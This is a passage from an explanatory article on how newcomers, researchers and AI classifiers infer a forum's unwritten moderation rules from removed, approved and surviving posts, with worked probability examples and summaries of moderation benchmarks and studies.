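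| Kind of comment | Share removed if forbidden | One survival favours "allowed" by | Survivals needed to reach 95 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynistic or vulgar slurs, large subreddits, 2016–17 | 4% | 1.04 to 1 | 111 |
| Any violation, invented forum | 10% | 1.11 to 1 | 44 |
| Pornographic links, large subreddits, 2016–17 | 35% | 1.5 to 1 | 11 |
| Personal attacks, r/sex, December 2022 | At most 41% | At most 1.7 to 1 | At least 9 |
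| Any violation, if moderators caught 90% | 90% | 10 to 1 | 2 |

The same number of surviving posts can be good evidence about one rule and almost worthless about another in the same community. A dozen pornographic links that stay up suggest that a subreddit allows them, while a dozen vulgar insults that stay up are very weak evidence that it allows insults.

How strongly a removal suggests a rule depends mostly on how rarely moderators remove compliant comments. If the invented forum's moderators wrongly removed 1% of compliant comments instead of 0.1%, one removal would favour "forbidden" by only 10 to 1. A newcomer who started with odds of 1 to 19 that the jokes were forbidden would still think they were probably allowed.

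Removals for other reasons have the same effect. Suppose moderators on r/legaladvice remove about 7% of comments for being off topic, whether or not they contain an attack. Even if they also removed every personal attack, one removed attack would favour "attacks are forbidden" by only about 14 to 1. A moderator's stated reason would help a great deal.

The newcomer will often see both outcomes. With *r* removals and *s* survivals, the ratio in favour of "forbidden" is 95ʳ / 1.11ˢ. The evidence favours "forbidden" once moderators have removed more than about one joke in 45. Three removals out of 100 favour it by about 35 to 1, even though a kind of comment that survives 97% of the time looks tolerated.

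Three removals out of 100 should also make the newcomer doubt the assumptions. If the jokes were forbidden, about ten should have been removed, and three or fewer removals would happen less than 1% of the time. If they were allowed, even one removal would be unusual. Perhaps the moderators remove cruel jokes about spelling and leave the rest. The calculation can't consider that possibility unless someone includes it.

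### When the cases are not independent

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the decisions are independent of each other, apart from depending on the same rule, and in moderation they often aren't.

Suppose the invented forum's moderators read one thread in ten and remove every forbidden comment in the threads they read. Their recall is still 10%. Now suppose the newcomer finds 44 jokes about spelling in a single thread, all still online. If the jokes are forbidden, there is a 90% chance that all 44 would stay online, because there is a 90% chance that no moderator read the thread. The 44 jokes together therefore provide about as much evidence as one, and the ratio is close to 1 to 1. If they had come from 44 different threads, the ratio would have been 95 to 1.

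Removals can mislead in the same way, and by a larger factor. If a moderator takes down a comment along with ten replies, a newcomer who treats the replies as independent evidence will count them as favouring "forbidden" by about 60 billion billion to 1, even though all ten may have been harmless. Whole-thread reviews like those in Alipour and colleagues' logs make this a common problem.

A keyword filter applies the same rule to every comment. Once AutoModerator has removed a comment for containing "entrenched", it will remove the next one too, whether the moderators object to the word or the filter catches it by accident. Every removal after the first therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence about which explanation is right, though a human's decision on one of those removals would.

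Image classifiers can also repeat a mistake. The Bluesky audit found a group of posts labeled as self-harm that shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. The people posting it were protesting the erasure of the history of slavery. Someone who counted each label as separate evidence would become very confident that Bluesky's self-harm policy covers historical photographs.

Moderation software also misses the same kinds of post repeatedly. Bluesky labels images using scores from a commercial classifier, and under the rules it published in 2024, a picture gets the self-harm label only if it scores at least 0.96. The researchers took 336 labelled images and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Among these matches they identified 36 unsafe posts that Bluesky's rules did not catch. Twenty-two had fairly high scores that fell short of the threshold. The other 14 had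 high scores in categories that Bluesky's rules did not use, such as suggestive content in general.

If no rule uses a score, every picture of that kind can get past the software, so a thousand of them online are no better evidence than one. They might be there because Bluesky allows them or because nobody wrote the rule.

It is safer to count everything one decision settled as one observation, whether the decision covered a thread, a filter pattern or a moderator's quick pass through the queue. Ten removals by different moderators in different threads and months are much stronger evidence than ten in one afternoon. Public logs make this grouping possible. With only a list of removed comments, a researcher can at best group them by thread and look for suspiciously common words.

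### What an approval adds

When a moderator explicitly approves a post, there is little doubt that they looked at it. Approvals are also fairly common where logs are public. Guo and Caine collected 3,374 approvals of comments and 5,685 removals.

The invented forum's totals do not show how many comments the moderators examined. If they examined 625 of the 5,000 violations and 500 of the 95,000 compliant comments, and judged 80% of each group correctly, they would have made the same 500 correct and 100 wrongful removals.

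| | Examined | Removed | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the enforced rule | 625 | 500 | 125 |
| Complies | 500 | 100 | 400 |

Among comments that a moderator examined, an allowed one has an 80% chance of approval and a forbidden one has a 20% chance. Each approval therefore favours "allowed" by 4 to 1, which is about as much evidence as 13 ordinary survivals. Four approvals with no removals would favour it by 256 to 1. The calculation no longer depends on how many violations the moderators fail to notice, because it leaves out the comments they never saw.

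An approved comment is more likely to break the rule than a surviving comment that nobody examined, even though approval is evidence that it follows the rule, because moderators mostly examine comments that already look suspicious. Of the 525 approved comments, 125 (24%) break the rule, compared with only about 4% of the unexamined survivors. Researchers should therefore compare approved comments with removed ones, not with the forum as a whole.

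*On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) used more than two years of public logs from 49 subreddits to compare comments that moderators had approved, removed or never reviewed. The approved comments contained more swearing, anger and toxic language than the unreviewed ones and were closer to the removed ones in these respects. Many came from heated arguments or dealt with race, gender or ideology. But they also had more elaborate sentences and higher scores from other members than either of the other groups. When Samory compared the comments by overall meaning, the results varied by subreddit.

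Some approved comments attacked the moderators themselves, such as "Time for the mods to delete every single post again." Park and colleagues counted violations of eight norms, and the norm against abusing or criticising moderators was among those that moderators enforced most often. Subreddits that publish their logs may be unusually tolerant of such complaints. Even so, the approvals show which complaints moderators will accept and which they won't, and removals alone cannot show that.

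Samory then trained simple classifiers in each subreddit to tell removed comments from unreviewed ones, the usual approach when approvals aren't available. Their median accuracy was 74% on that task but fell to 58% when they had to tell removed comments from approved ones. Classifiers trained with approvals reached 66%, so the second task is harder even with that training.

The classifiers trained on unreviewed comments recognised only 46% of the comments that moderators had reviewed and approved, so as automatic moderators they would have removed more than half of them. They tended to misclassify comments with swear words, sexual references or accusations, which are rare among unreviewed comments and common among removed ones.

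## Learning rules from surviving posts alone

Newcomers and many developers can learn only from surviving posts. Even if all of those posts followed the rules, they might not be enough to show what the rules are.

### Gold's theorem

In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that no learner can learn certain collections of languages from correct sentences alone. Gold defined a language as a set of sentences, so the theorem also applies to the set of posts that a forum permits.

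Suppose a forum may have an unpublished limit on the length of posts. The limit could be any number of words, or there could be no limit. A learner sees permitted posts one at a time, and every permitted post eventually appears. The learner guesses the rule after each post and succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right.

A cautious learner could always guess that the length limit equals the longest post so far. This works for any limit, but if there is no limit, longer posts keep arriving and the learner never settles on an answer. A bolder learner could decide after seeing a 1,000-word post that there is no limit, but if the limit is 1,000 words, no later post will contradict them. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, quote Gold's point that if you guess too large a language, "the sample will never tell you ...".

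No other strategy avoids both failures, as Johnson (2004) shows with a short proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. In the proof, an opponent chooses the order of the posts to defeat a particular learner. The opponent shows one-word posts until the learner settles on a one-word limit, then adds two-word posts until the learner settles on a two-word limit, and so on. If the learner ever fails to settle on the current limit, the opponent never shows longer posts, and the learner has failed on that limit. If the learner settles every time, the posts keep getting longer, so the right answer is "no limit", which the learner never settles on.

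The same argument works for any collection of rules that includes an endless series of ever more permissive ones, plus a rule that permits everything any of them permits. Dana Angluin later worked out which collections a learner can learn. Each rule must permit some finite set of posts that no stricter rule in the collection fully permits. "No limit" fails this test because any finite set of posts has a longest one, so a limit of that length permits the whole set.

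Johnson lists several common misreadings of the theorem. The theorem doesn't imply that any single rule is too complicated to learn, because the cautious strategy would always work if the learner knew that the forum had some limit. It also applies to sophisticated learners as well as naive ones, since a preference for simple rules, for example, would not defeat the opponent.

The theorem also requires the learner to get the rule exactly right for every possible sequence of posts, including sequences designed to mislead. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth, a limit that causes no trouble for real calculators. Gold's theorem does not rule out a newcomer getting a forum's rules roughly right from ordinary posts.

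The learner could work out the length limit if it also saw forbidden posts marked as forbidden. It could guess "no limit" until one appeared, and from then on guess the length of the longest permitted post it had seen. A reliable record of removals would provide these examples.

A newcomer may only want to write posts that the forum permits. A post no longer than one already permitted is safe whatever the length limit is. *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) describes a more general result, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024: a learner can eventually produce valid new examples from any countable family of languages, including families that defeat Gold's learner. A newcomer can therefore learn to post acceptably without ever learning exactly what the forum forbids.

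All of this assumes that every example is valid, which is not true of surviving posts. If one post of 2,000 words slips past a limit of 1,000, the cautious learner's guess will be wrong forever. According to *Generation from Noisy Examples*, the standard way to model such errors allows only a finite number of them. The errors never end on a forum whose moderators keep missing violations. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) credits Jain (1994) with extending Gold's model to infinitely many errors, with limits on how densely they occur. *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025) proves that a learner can handle some collections if it knows the number of invalid examples, but not if it knows only that the number is finite.

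### When absence is evidence

Ordinary members don't choose their posts to defeat a learner. Vitányi and Chater assume instead that each example is an independent random draw from a process a computer could simulate. Under mild further conditions, their algorithm will, with probability 1, eventually settle on exactly the right probabilities. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues that nearly all the classes of language that interest linguists become learnable if sentences come from an ergodic process, roughly one where a long enough sample reveals the true frequencies.

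These results show that a learner can discover how often each kind of post appears, but they don't explain why some kinds never appear. A baking forum may have no posts about tax law even though nobody has banned them.

The absence of a kind of post suggests a rule against it only if such posts would be expected without the rule. Suppose a newcomer reads 500 posts and finds no political jokes. If political jokes would make up 1% of posts without a rule, the chance of finding none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. If a rule kept every such joke off the forum, the chance would be 1, so finding none is about 150 times as likely with the rule as without it. If political jokes would make up only 0.1% of posts without a rule, the chance of finding none is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so finding none is less than twice as likely with the rule as without it.

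If a kind of post would make up a share *p* of all posts when no rule forbade it, its absence from *n* posts favours a rule by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the number of posts needed for this evidence to be as strong as one removal on the invented forum, which favoured "forbidden" by 95 to 1.

| Share of posts if there were no rule | Absence from 500 posts favours a rule by | Posts needed to reach 95 to 1 |
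|---|---|---|
| 1% | 152 to 1 | 454 |
| 0.5% | 12 to 1 | 909 |
| 0.1% | 1.6 to 1 | 4,552 |
| 0.01% | 1.05 to 1 | 45,537 |

The calculation also assumes that a rule would keep out every political joke, but the invented forum's moderators remove only one violation in ten. If nothing else discouraged the jokes, a rule would reduce them from 1% of posts to about 0.9%, and their absence from 500 posts would favour a rule by less than 2 to 1. When moderators miss this many violations, the absence of a kind of post is mainly evidence of a rule that members follow voluntarily or that a filter enforces.

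Allowing for some missed violations makes the inference more robust. Suppose a rule would keep out 90% of political jokes. Finding none in 500 posts then favours the rule by about 92 to 1, and finding exactly one still favours it by about 9 to 1. A newcomer who assumed perfect enforcement would have to abandon the rule after seeing one joke.

### Not knowing what people would otherwise post

A newcomer rarely knows how common a kind of post would be without a rule against it. *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence* (Zhao, 2026) works out how this uncertainty weakens the evidence. The paper is about how language learners decide that a phrase they have never heard is wrong, but the mathematics applies here too.

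Suppose the newcomer's best estimate is again 1%, but they are very unsure of it. A standard way to express this is a beta distribution, a curve over possible shares whose shape is set by two numbers. With the numbers 1 and 99, the average is 1% and shares close to zero are the most likely. The chance of seeing no political jokes in *n* posts is then 99/(99 + *n*). For 500 posts, this is about 0.17, so the absence favours a rule by only 6 to 1 instead of 150 to 1.

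Each extra post without a political joke makes a rule against them more likely, but it also makes it more likely that hardly anyone wants to post one. This limits how much reading more posts helps. After 1,000 posts, the absence of political jokes favours a rule by 11 to 1. It would favour a rule by more than 23,000 to 1 if we knew that political jokes would make up 1% of posts in the absence of a rule.

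Reading posts on another forum can be more useful. Suppose the newcomer reads 1,000 posts on a comparable forum that allows political jokes, and finds ten jokes. Their best estimate of how often such jokes appear when allowed is still 1%, but they are much surer of it, and the original 500 posts without a joke now favour a rule against them by about 63 to 1. This only works if the two forums are comparable. Zhao proves more generally that the more often related expressions turn up, the more the absence of the target expression counts against it.

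Zhao also breaks down the share of expected posts into two parts, how often an occasion for the expression arises and how often somebody then chooses it. A joke about someone's spelling requires a misspelled word and a reader who feels like joking about it. If such jokes would make up 1% of comments, perhaps 2% of comments offer an occasion and half of those lead to a joke, or perhaps half offer an occasion and only 2% of those lead to a joke. We can tell these cases apart by counting misspellings as well as jokes, but not by counting jokes alone.

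Suppose the newcomer finds ten misspellings that nobody joked about. If half of misspellings would attract a joke without a rule against it, the lack of jokes favours such a rule by about 1,000 to 1. If only 2% would, it favours the rule by about 1.2 to 1.

By this reasoning, a newcomer can lose confidence fastest in the kinds of post they were most sure were allowed. In an example with Zhao's numbers, a newcomer starts out 90% sure that a forum allows thank-you posts and 60% sure that it allows job adverts. They expect thank-you posts to make up 30% of posts if allowed, and job adverts 4%. After seeing six posts with neither, they should be about 51% sure that thank-you posts are allowed and 54% sure that job adverts are.

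Some evidence suggests that people do reason about occasions. Zhao reanalysed experiments in which adults and children learned small invented languages. Learners became more reluctant to accept a combination they had never heard when they had heard another form express the same meaning. Their ratings also helped slightly in predicting what they later said. Across 399 participants, adding the ratings to a statistical model raised the probability it gave to each actual choice by about 4% on average.

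If a forum's members keep describing products in detail but never link to them, that suggests a rule against links, because they had occasion to post one and didn't. Members who never mention products provide no such evidence.

### Newcomers who match the tone before they post

Some features of a community are common enough to learn from a small sample. In *Quick, Community-Specific Learning*, Rajadesingan, Resnick and Budak (2020) studied 65 political subreddits whose level of toxicity was stable and differed from the average. They measured toxicity with Perspective, a classifier trained on people's judgements of whether a comment was rude or disrespectful enough to drive others away.

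Newcomers could resemble existing members because politer people choose politer subreddits, because people adjust before or after their first comment, or because those who don't fit in leave. To separate these explanations, the researchers compared newcomers' first comments with the same people's comments in other political subreddits the month before, with the comments of people who hadn't joined, and with what the newcomers did afterwards.

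Newcomers had made most of the adjustment by their first comment. For every percentage point by which a subreddit's toxicity differed from the average, their first comments there were about 0.59 points closer to its level than their earlier comments elsewhere. People's choice of subreddit accounted for another 0.28 points. Misfits leaving accounted for about 0.1 points, and learning after the first comment accounted for almost none.

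On r/NeutralPolitics, 4.2% of comments were toxic, compared with 22.2% across political subreddits. Newcomers' first comments there were toxic 13.2 percentage points less often than their comments elsewhere. On r/uncensorednews, which was more toxic than average, newcomers' first comments were toxic 10.4 points more often. The newcomers' behavior in other subreddits did not change.

Simple probability helps to explain how they could learn so quickly. Suppose someone reads 20 comments from different threads on r/NeutralPolitics and finds that one is toxic. That result is about 10 times as likely if 4.2% of comments are toxic as it is if 22.2% are. Toxic comments are so common in political discussion that a reader soon notices when they are scarce. Few readers would notice the absence of something that normally appears in one comment in 1,000.

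Rajadesingan and colleagues suggest that norms about toxicity are easier to grasp than norms such as NoSleep's rule about treating stories as true. This may be why newcomers can match a subreddit's tone and still have posts removed without warning, as happened to most of the people Jhaver and colleagues surveyed.

The study can't show that newcomers learned only from surviving posts. They may have read the published rules or had an earlier comment removed. The researchers could not recover the text of 57% of removed comments, and more than 90% of those were removed within 30 seconds, probably by AutoModerator, so some apparent first comments may have been second attempts. But AutoModerator's removals can't explain why newcomers to unusually toxic subreddits became more toxic. A "newcomer" may also have been reading for months before commenting.

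### Treating typical replies as acceptable

Gerard and Volkova's *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (March 2026) presents a method, DGRO, for training language models directly on what a community accepts. The method is based on the idea that accepted replies resemble one another, while rejected ones tend to be unusual. DGRO therefore treats a reply as better if it is closer to what people usually say in similar conversations.

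It works as follows:

1. A program turns every accepted reply, and the conversation it answered, into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers that acts as a position in space, so that texts with similar meanings are close together.
2. For a new conversation, the program finds the 150 most similar past conversations and collects the replies to them.
3. It scores each candidate reply by how densely those 150 replies cluster around it. A past reply in the same position as the candidate contributes 1, and the contribution shrinks with distance. With the usual formula, exp(−*d*²/2σ²), a reply at distance σ contributes about 0.61 and one at 3σ about 0.01. The program sets σ from the typical distance between replies.
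4. It pairs up candidates and labels the one with the higher score "preferred".
5. It trains a language model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard technique that makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. Normally people supply these preferences.

Gerard and Volkova first tested the score on pairs of Reddit replies where members' votes showed which reply they preferred. Across seven subreddits, members preferred the denser reply between 57% (r/askculinary) and 72% (r/askhistorians) of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a model trained on human preferences was right between 65% and 80% of the time. A version of the score that compared each reply with a random sample of all replies, instead of with replies to similar conversations, did worse in every subreddit.

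The embeddings in this test came from a pool of both preferred and non-preferred replies, so the test showed that typical replies tend to get more votes than unusual ones. It did not test whether moderators are more likely to remove unusual replies.

The researchers then trained models for communities where nobody had collected preferences: eating disorder support groups on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VK that document a conflict. Three language models judged which replies were more relevant and authentic. Their rankings agreed strongly with those of experts on a sample of 200 examples.

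The judges preferred DGRO to the untrained model in 72% to 81% of comparisons. A fairer test is against a model trained to imitate the same community's posts, since both have the same data. There, DGRO won between 54% and 58% of the time, a fairly small advantage. (For the Reddit group, the paper's text gives 58.8% and its table gives 53.8%.)

Missed violations affect DGRO most when they occur together. On the invented forum, about 4.5% of surviving comments break the rule, so an average set of 150 would contain about seven violations. If these were all different, they would barely affect the scores. But suppose the new conversation is a heated argument, and 60 of the 150 replies to similar arguments contain insults that no moderator saw. Because the density depends on how common a reply is, an insulting reply would be close to many of those 60 and score highly, while a calm reply that made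 an unusual point might be close to none of the 150.

DGRO can also mistake a rare reply for an unacceptable one, which is the tax law problem again. A question from an unusual kind of member may score badly because few such people belong to the group. A natural remedy would be to compare each reply's density in the community with its density in conversations without the rule, such as the same people's posts elsewhere. A reply would then be suspicious only if it was rare in the community but common elsewhere. This would need good data on what people post elsewhere, and it still wouldn't remove the insults.

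In some communities, even a perfect record of what members accept would be a bad guide to how a model should behave. Gerard and Volkova warn that DGRO also reproduces harmful norms and misinformation. This is a danger in an eating disorder group, where an authentic reply could still encourage someone to starve themselves. The judges compared relevance and authenticity, so we can learn little about safety from their preferences.

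Gerard and Volkova also point out that people could manipulate the method with coordinated votes and that it leaves out members who only read or have left. They recommend using it only for analysis unless the community consents to its deployment and has some means of redress.

### Tolerated and admired

DGRO's data mixes posts that a community admires with posts that it merely tolerates by leaving them up. Votes give some information about admiration, and researchers have used them to find out what communities value.

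*Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) studies 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. The researchers asked GPT-4o to name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's score, then grouped the answers into 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Two people checked a sample and found that 77% of the qualities the model had named were present.

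Humour was valued in all 80 subreddits in 2016 and in all but r/legaladvice in 2022. The researchers also scored comments for politeness, supportiveness and agreement. But in about four fifths of the subreddits with a statistically significant result, comments with higher scores were less likely to be highly upvoted.

Members also admired some comments that many communities would forbid. In 135 cases, GPT-4o classified the comment as not deserving its votes. The most common reason was offensive or derogatory language (58 cases), and another 25 cases involved personal attacks or harassment.

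The researchers noticed that some missing values matched published rules. "Guidance" was not among the values for r/depression or r/Showerthoughts, both of which restrict advice. But "Guidance" appeared in at most 20 of the 80 subreddits, so at least three quarters lacked it. By the test for absence, not finding it in any one subreddit favours a rule by no more than about 1.3 to 1. Someone who didn't already know the rules could not have inferred them from the missing value.

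Recognising what a particular community admires is difficult for language models. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) assembled 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. For each subreddit, half the comments had scores in the top 5% and half had scores below the 70th percentile, and models had to tell the two groups apart. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5.

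A fairly small model trained separately on each subreddit gave the best result, 0.74. Training it on all 15 together gave 0.73, so most of what it learned was not specific to one community. Among prompted general models, GPT-4o did best, reaching 0.62 when given the comment being answered and a description of the subreddit. With simple prompts, general models rejected more than 80% of the comments that members valued. GPT-4o tended to mark down short jokes and swearing, and in gaming subreddits it often labelled in-jokes as irrelevant.

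The scores for prompting are probably out of date, since much stronger models exist in December 2026. Ranking comments by how non-toxic they were gave an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, and that result doesn't depend on the strength of the model. A polite comment can still get few votes. Rajadesingan and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.028) between a comment's toxicity and its score in political subreddits.

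Votes also depend on when a comment appears and how many people see it, so a low score is very weak evidence that a comment breaks a rule. On the invented forum, the lowest-scoring 70% of surviving comments would number about 69,600. Even if all 4,500 missed violations were among them, more than 93% of these comments would comply.

Both upvote studies excluded removed comments from the start. Their "low" comments are ones that moderators left up but members found unremarkable, mildly disliked or arrived too late to read. A model could learn to separate these perfectly from the highly upvoted comments without training on any comments that moderators removed.

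## Predicting which posts moderators remove

Researchers who have both removed and surviving comments can train a classifier to tell them apart, then test it on moderator decisions it was not trained on. The classifier's score depends heavily on which comments they test it on and how many violations the moderators missed.

### Training on moderators' decisions

*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) used a typical design. It took 15 popular subreddits from the 2016–17 collection of removed comments that Chandrasekharan and colleagues published, and drew 5,000 removed and 5,000 retained comments from each. The label was whether moderators had removed the comment. Each comment came with the preceding comment in the conversation and the subreddit's rules.

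For each subreddit, the researchers fine-tuned small language models (fewer than 15 billion parameters), which means they trained existing models further, on 8,000 of the comments. The models were trained to answer "True" for removed comments and "False" for the others. The researchers then tested them on the remaining 2,000 comments.

The best small model agreed with the moderators on 78% of test comments, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o, which had the rules but no training on the subreddit's decisions, scored 66%. It raised fewer false alarms than the small model but caught only 45% of the removed comments, compared with 78%. Showing GPT-4o two or four randomly chosen past decisions helped little or not at all.

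The averages hide wide differences between communities. The small models averaged 91% on r/changemyview but only 60% on r/AskReddit.

Researchers use equal numbers of removed and retained comments because a classifier trained on all comments could achieve very high accuracy by never removing any. On the invented forum, such a classifier would match the moderators' decisions 99.4% of the time.

Balancing the sample also changes what the classifier learns. Suppose a developer takes all 600 removed comments from the invented forum and a random 600 of the 99,400 retained ones. Each retained comment has about a 1 in 166 chance of being included. If moderators remove only 4% of vulgar slurs, as Park and colleagues found in large subreddits, then out of 1,000 slurs the sample will contain the 40 removed and about six of the 960 retained. The classifier will learn that slurs usually get removed.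 It will tend to flag any kind of comment that moderators remove more often than the forum's average of 0.6%.

Balancing the sample helps someone who wants to learn the enforced rule, because only about 27 of the 600 retained comments in it would be violations that moderators missed. The sample would still include all 100 wrongful removals, so these become the larger source of wrong labels. Balancing can't help with a kind of violation that moderators never notice, because every example of it will be labeled "retained".

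The retained comments also need to resemble the removed ones in everything except how moderators treated them. If the removed comments came from an election month and the retained ones did not, a classifier could score well by recognising politicians' names. *Watch Your Language* (2023) drew 500 removed and 500 retained comments per subreddit from the same period. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that predicted a decision were proxies for something outside the text, such as the time of day. Its data includes posts removed from r/Jokes and similar subreddits.

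### One model per community or one for all

Most communities don't have 5,000 removals to learn from, but they could borrow a model trained on another community. Zhan and colleagues tested how well this works. On r/movies, models trained on r/aww (cute animals) and r/nba (basketball) reached 80%. On r/askscience, the best borrowed models reached only 65%. Models from communities of similar size, or with similar descriptions or rules, were not reliably better. On r/AskReddit, models from at least seven other communities did better than the subreddit's own.

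*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combined models from seven subreddits. For each new comment, the program estimated which of the seven communities it most resembled and took a vote among the corresponding models. On 30 subreddits that none of the models had trained on, the best version had an F1 score of 0.72. A single model trained on all seven subreddits scored 0.66, and GPT-4o scored 0.52. Results again varied by community, with one version of the combined system scoring from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a video game subreddit.

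Another approach is to train one model that reads each community's rules before deciding. Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) built such a system, called ModQ, in *Asking For It*. The better of its two versions compares a comment with every rule on the community's list and picks the rule that fits best. It is small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card.

They trained it on Lemmy's public logs, using 19,016 removed comments and 21,518 retained ones from 413 communities. Unlike most Reddit data, the logs show which rules were in force at the time of each removal, and they let the researchers exclude mass removals and comments that moderators later restored. About 80% of the moderators' reasons in the final dataset cited a rule by number, and the researchers matched the others to rules by wording.

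ModQ's F1 score for recognising retained comments was 0.87 on Lemmy and 0.86 on the NormVio data from Reddit. A much simpler classifier, which only weighs how often each word appears in removed and retained comments, scored 0.76 on the same Lemmy task, so much of the information needed for this task is in the comments' vocabulary. ModQ's scores fell on 20 communities and 20 rules left out of its training, though it still beat earlier systems in nearly every category. Its most common mistake was classifying a violation as safe.

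### PluRule

The benchmark *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, May 2026) is much harder. To build it, the researchers searched about nine million comments by moderators for ones whose wording closely matched a rule of the same subreddit. A language model then discarded those in which the moderator was only discussing the rule. This left 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits. Three of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and found 96 correct.

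The dataset pairs each violating comment with one from the same discussion that received no moderator reply, chosen to share as much of the preceding conversation as possible. A model therefore can't succeed just by detecting a difference in topic. It is given the subreddit's description, its rules and the conversation, and must choose either the rule that the comment broke or "No rules broken".

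Half the comments are labelled compliant, so a model that always answered "No rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%, and the smaller open models scored about 50% or less. Giving GPT-5.2 the conversation, the original post and who was speaking improved its score by only 2.7 percentage points. It scored highest on rules about civility (69%) and reached 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and 43% on low effort.

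GPT-5.2 is more capable than the comparison with 50% suggests. It named the exact rule for 43% of violations, while a model that always answers "No rules broken" finds none. Someone choosing at random from a typical subreddit's rules would name the right one about 12% of the time.

Some of the GPT-5.2 answers that the benchmark counted as wrong were reasonable. In a discussion on r/santamonica about a hotel, one member told another "You must work for Dell" and called Dell "a right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other members, which the comment arguably broke too.

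The "compliant" comments are ones that no moderator answered, so some will be violations that moderators missed. These mislabeled comments can't explain most of GPT-5.2's errors, though. Even if a tenth of the "compliant" comments broke a rule and GPT-5.2 had named the right rule for each of those, correcting the labels would raise its score by only five points.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark probably over-represents milder violations. Kachwala and colleagues warn that serious offences often disappear without a public explanation, and that communities whose moderators remove comments silently are under-represented. Comments qualify because a moderator replied to them, so some violations may have received only a warning. The moderators' replies date from 2005 to 2023, but the rules are those of November 2025, so a few labels may refer to rules that have since changed.

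GPT-5.2 scored much lower on PluRule than ModQ did on its own test, but ModQ had trained on thousands of decisions and GPT-5.2 had been given none. ModQ's retained comments were also a random sample from each community, which makes them easier to distinguish from removed ones. Models much stronger than GPT-5.2 are available as of December 2026 and might do better on PluRule.

### Showing a model past decisions

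A model can consult a community's past decisions without having been trained on them. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on PluRule with Jev, a model that reads ordinary text but returns a choice with probabilities instead of a written answer. For each comment, their program found the five most similar past cases from the same subreddit and gave Jev those cases, their outcomes, and the full list of rules.

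In six communities with many past cases, this raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%. It named the exact rule for 62% of violations, up from 37%. Across PluRule's whole test set, accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 53.6%.

The smaller gain is probably due to missing precedents. PluRule's training data covers 861 of the 1,989 communities, and each of the others contributes one pair to the test, so about 40% of the test pairs had no past cases to retrieve. If Jev's accuracy on those pairs stayed the same, it must have improved by almost nine points on the rest.

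Jev's highest score on the whole test set was 58.3%, slightly above GPT-5.2's. The version that achieved it was given past cases but no written rules, and could choose only "No rules broken" or a rule that one of those cases had broken. It named the right rule for just 26.5% of violations, but scored well because it correctly cleared 90% of the compliant comments. It did so partly because many communities had no past cases, which left "No rules broken" as the only option. A moderator would probably prefer the version with 53.6% accuracy, which identified 44% of violations.

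Past cases don't help every model. Laya, a second model of the same type, gained 1.4 points on the whole test set but lost 1.4 in the six large communities.

Jev could also use past cases without the rules' names. In a test based on Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the policies' names with arbitrary codes. Jev assigned the right code, or correctly indicated that no policy applied, 52.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% with the real names.

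*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea further with a system developed at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. For each new post, the system finds the 16 closest matches in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each sufficiently similar match counts as a vote for its own label, and if none is similar enough, the post goes to a human. When the policy changes, staff relabel the cases instead of retraining the model. The researchers tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, including 10,000 whose correct label changed with the policy. In its best categories, precision was 86.8% and recall 90.1%.

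A system like this can follow a rule that nobody has put into words, as long as the labels are good. Mazzoni and Failla warn that past cases may carry old inconsistencies and biases into new decisions. Missed violations are a particular danger, because if the library contains an insult that moderators overlooked, labelled as acceptable, that example will count toward keeping the next similar insult.

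Written policies and past decisions can work about equally well. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested models on Bluesky posts that they had labelled by hand. On randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with Bluesky's written policy and 0.59 with the best selection of past examples. With the examples, it took about three times as long and cost about three times as much to run.

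### Why precision falls on a real forum

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of the comments that moderators removed and 20% of those they left up. If the test set contains equal numbers of each, the classifier's precision is 80%, meaning that moderators removed four out of five of the comments it flagged.

On the invented forum, the same classifier flags 480 of the 600 removed comments and 19,880 of the 99,400 retained ones. Its measured precision is therefore 2.4%, since moderators had removed only 480 of the 20,360 comments it flags. Precision is lower than before because retained comments are now far more numerous, although the classifier is no worse.

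If moderators remove a share *π* of all comments, the measured precision is

0.8*π* / (0.8*π* + 0.2(1 − *π*)).

| Share of comments that moderators removed | Measured precision |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 0.6% (invented forum) | 2.4% |

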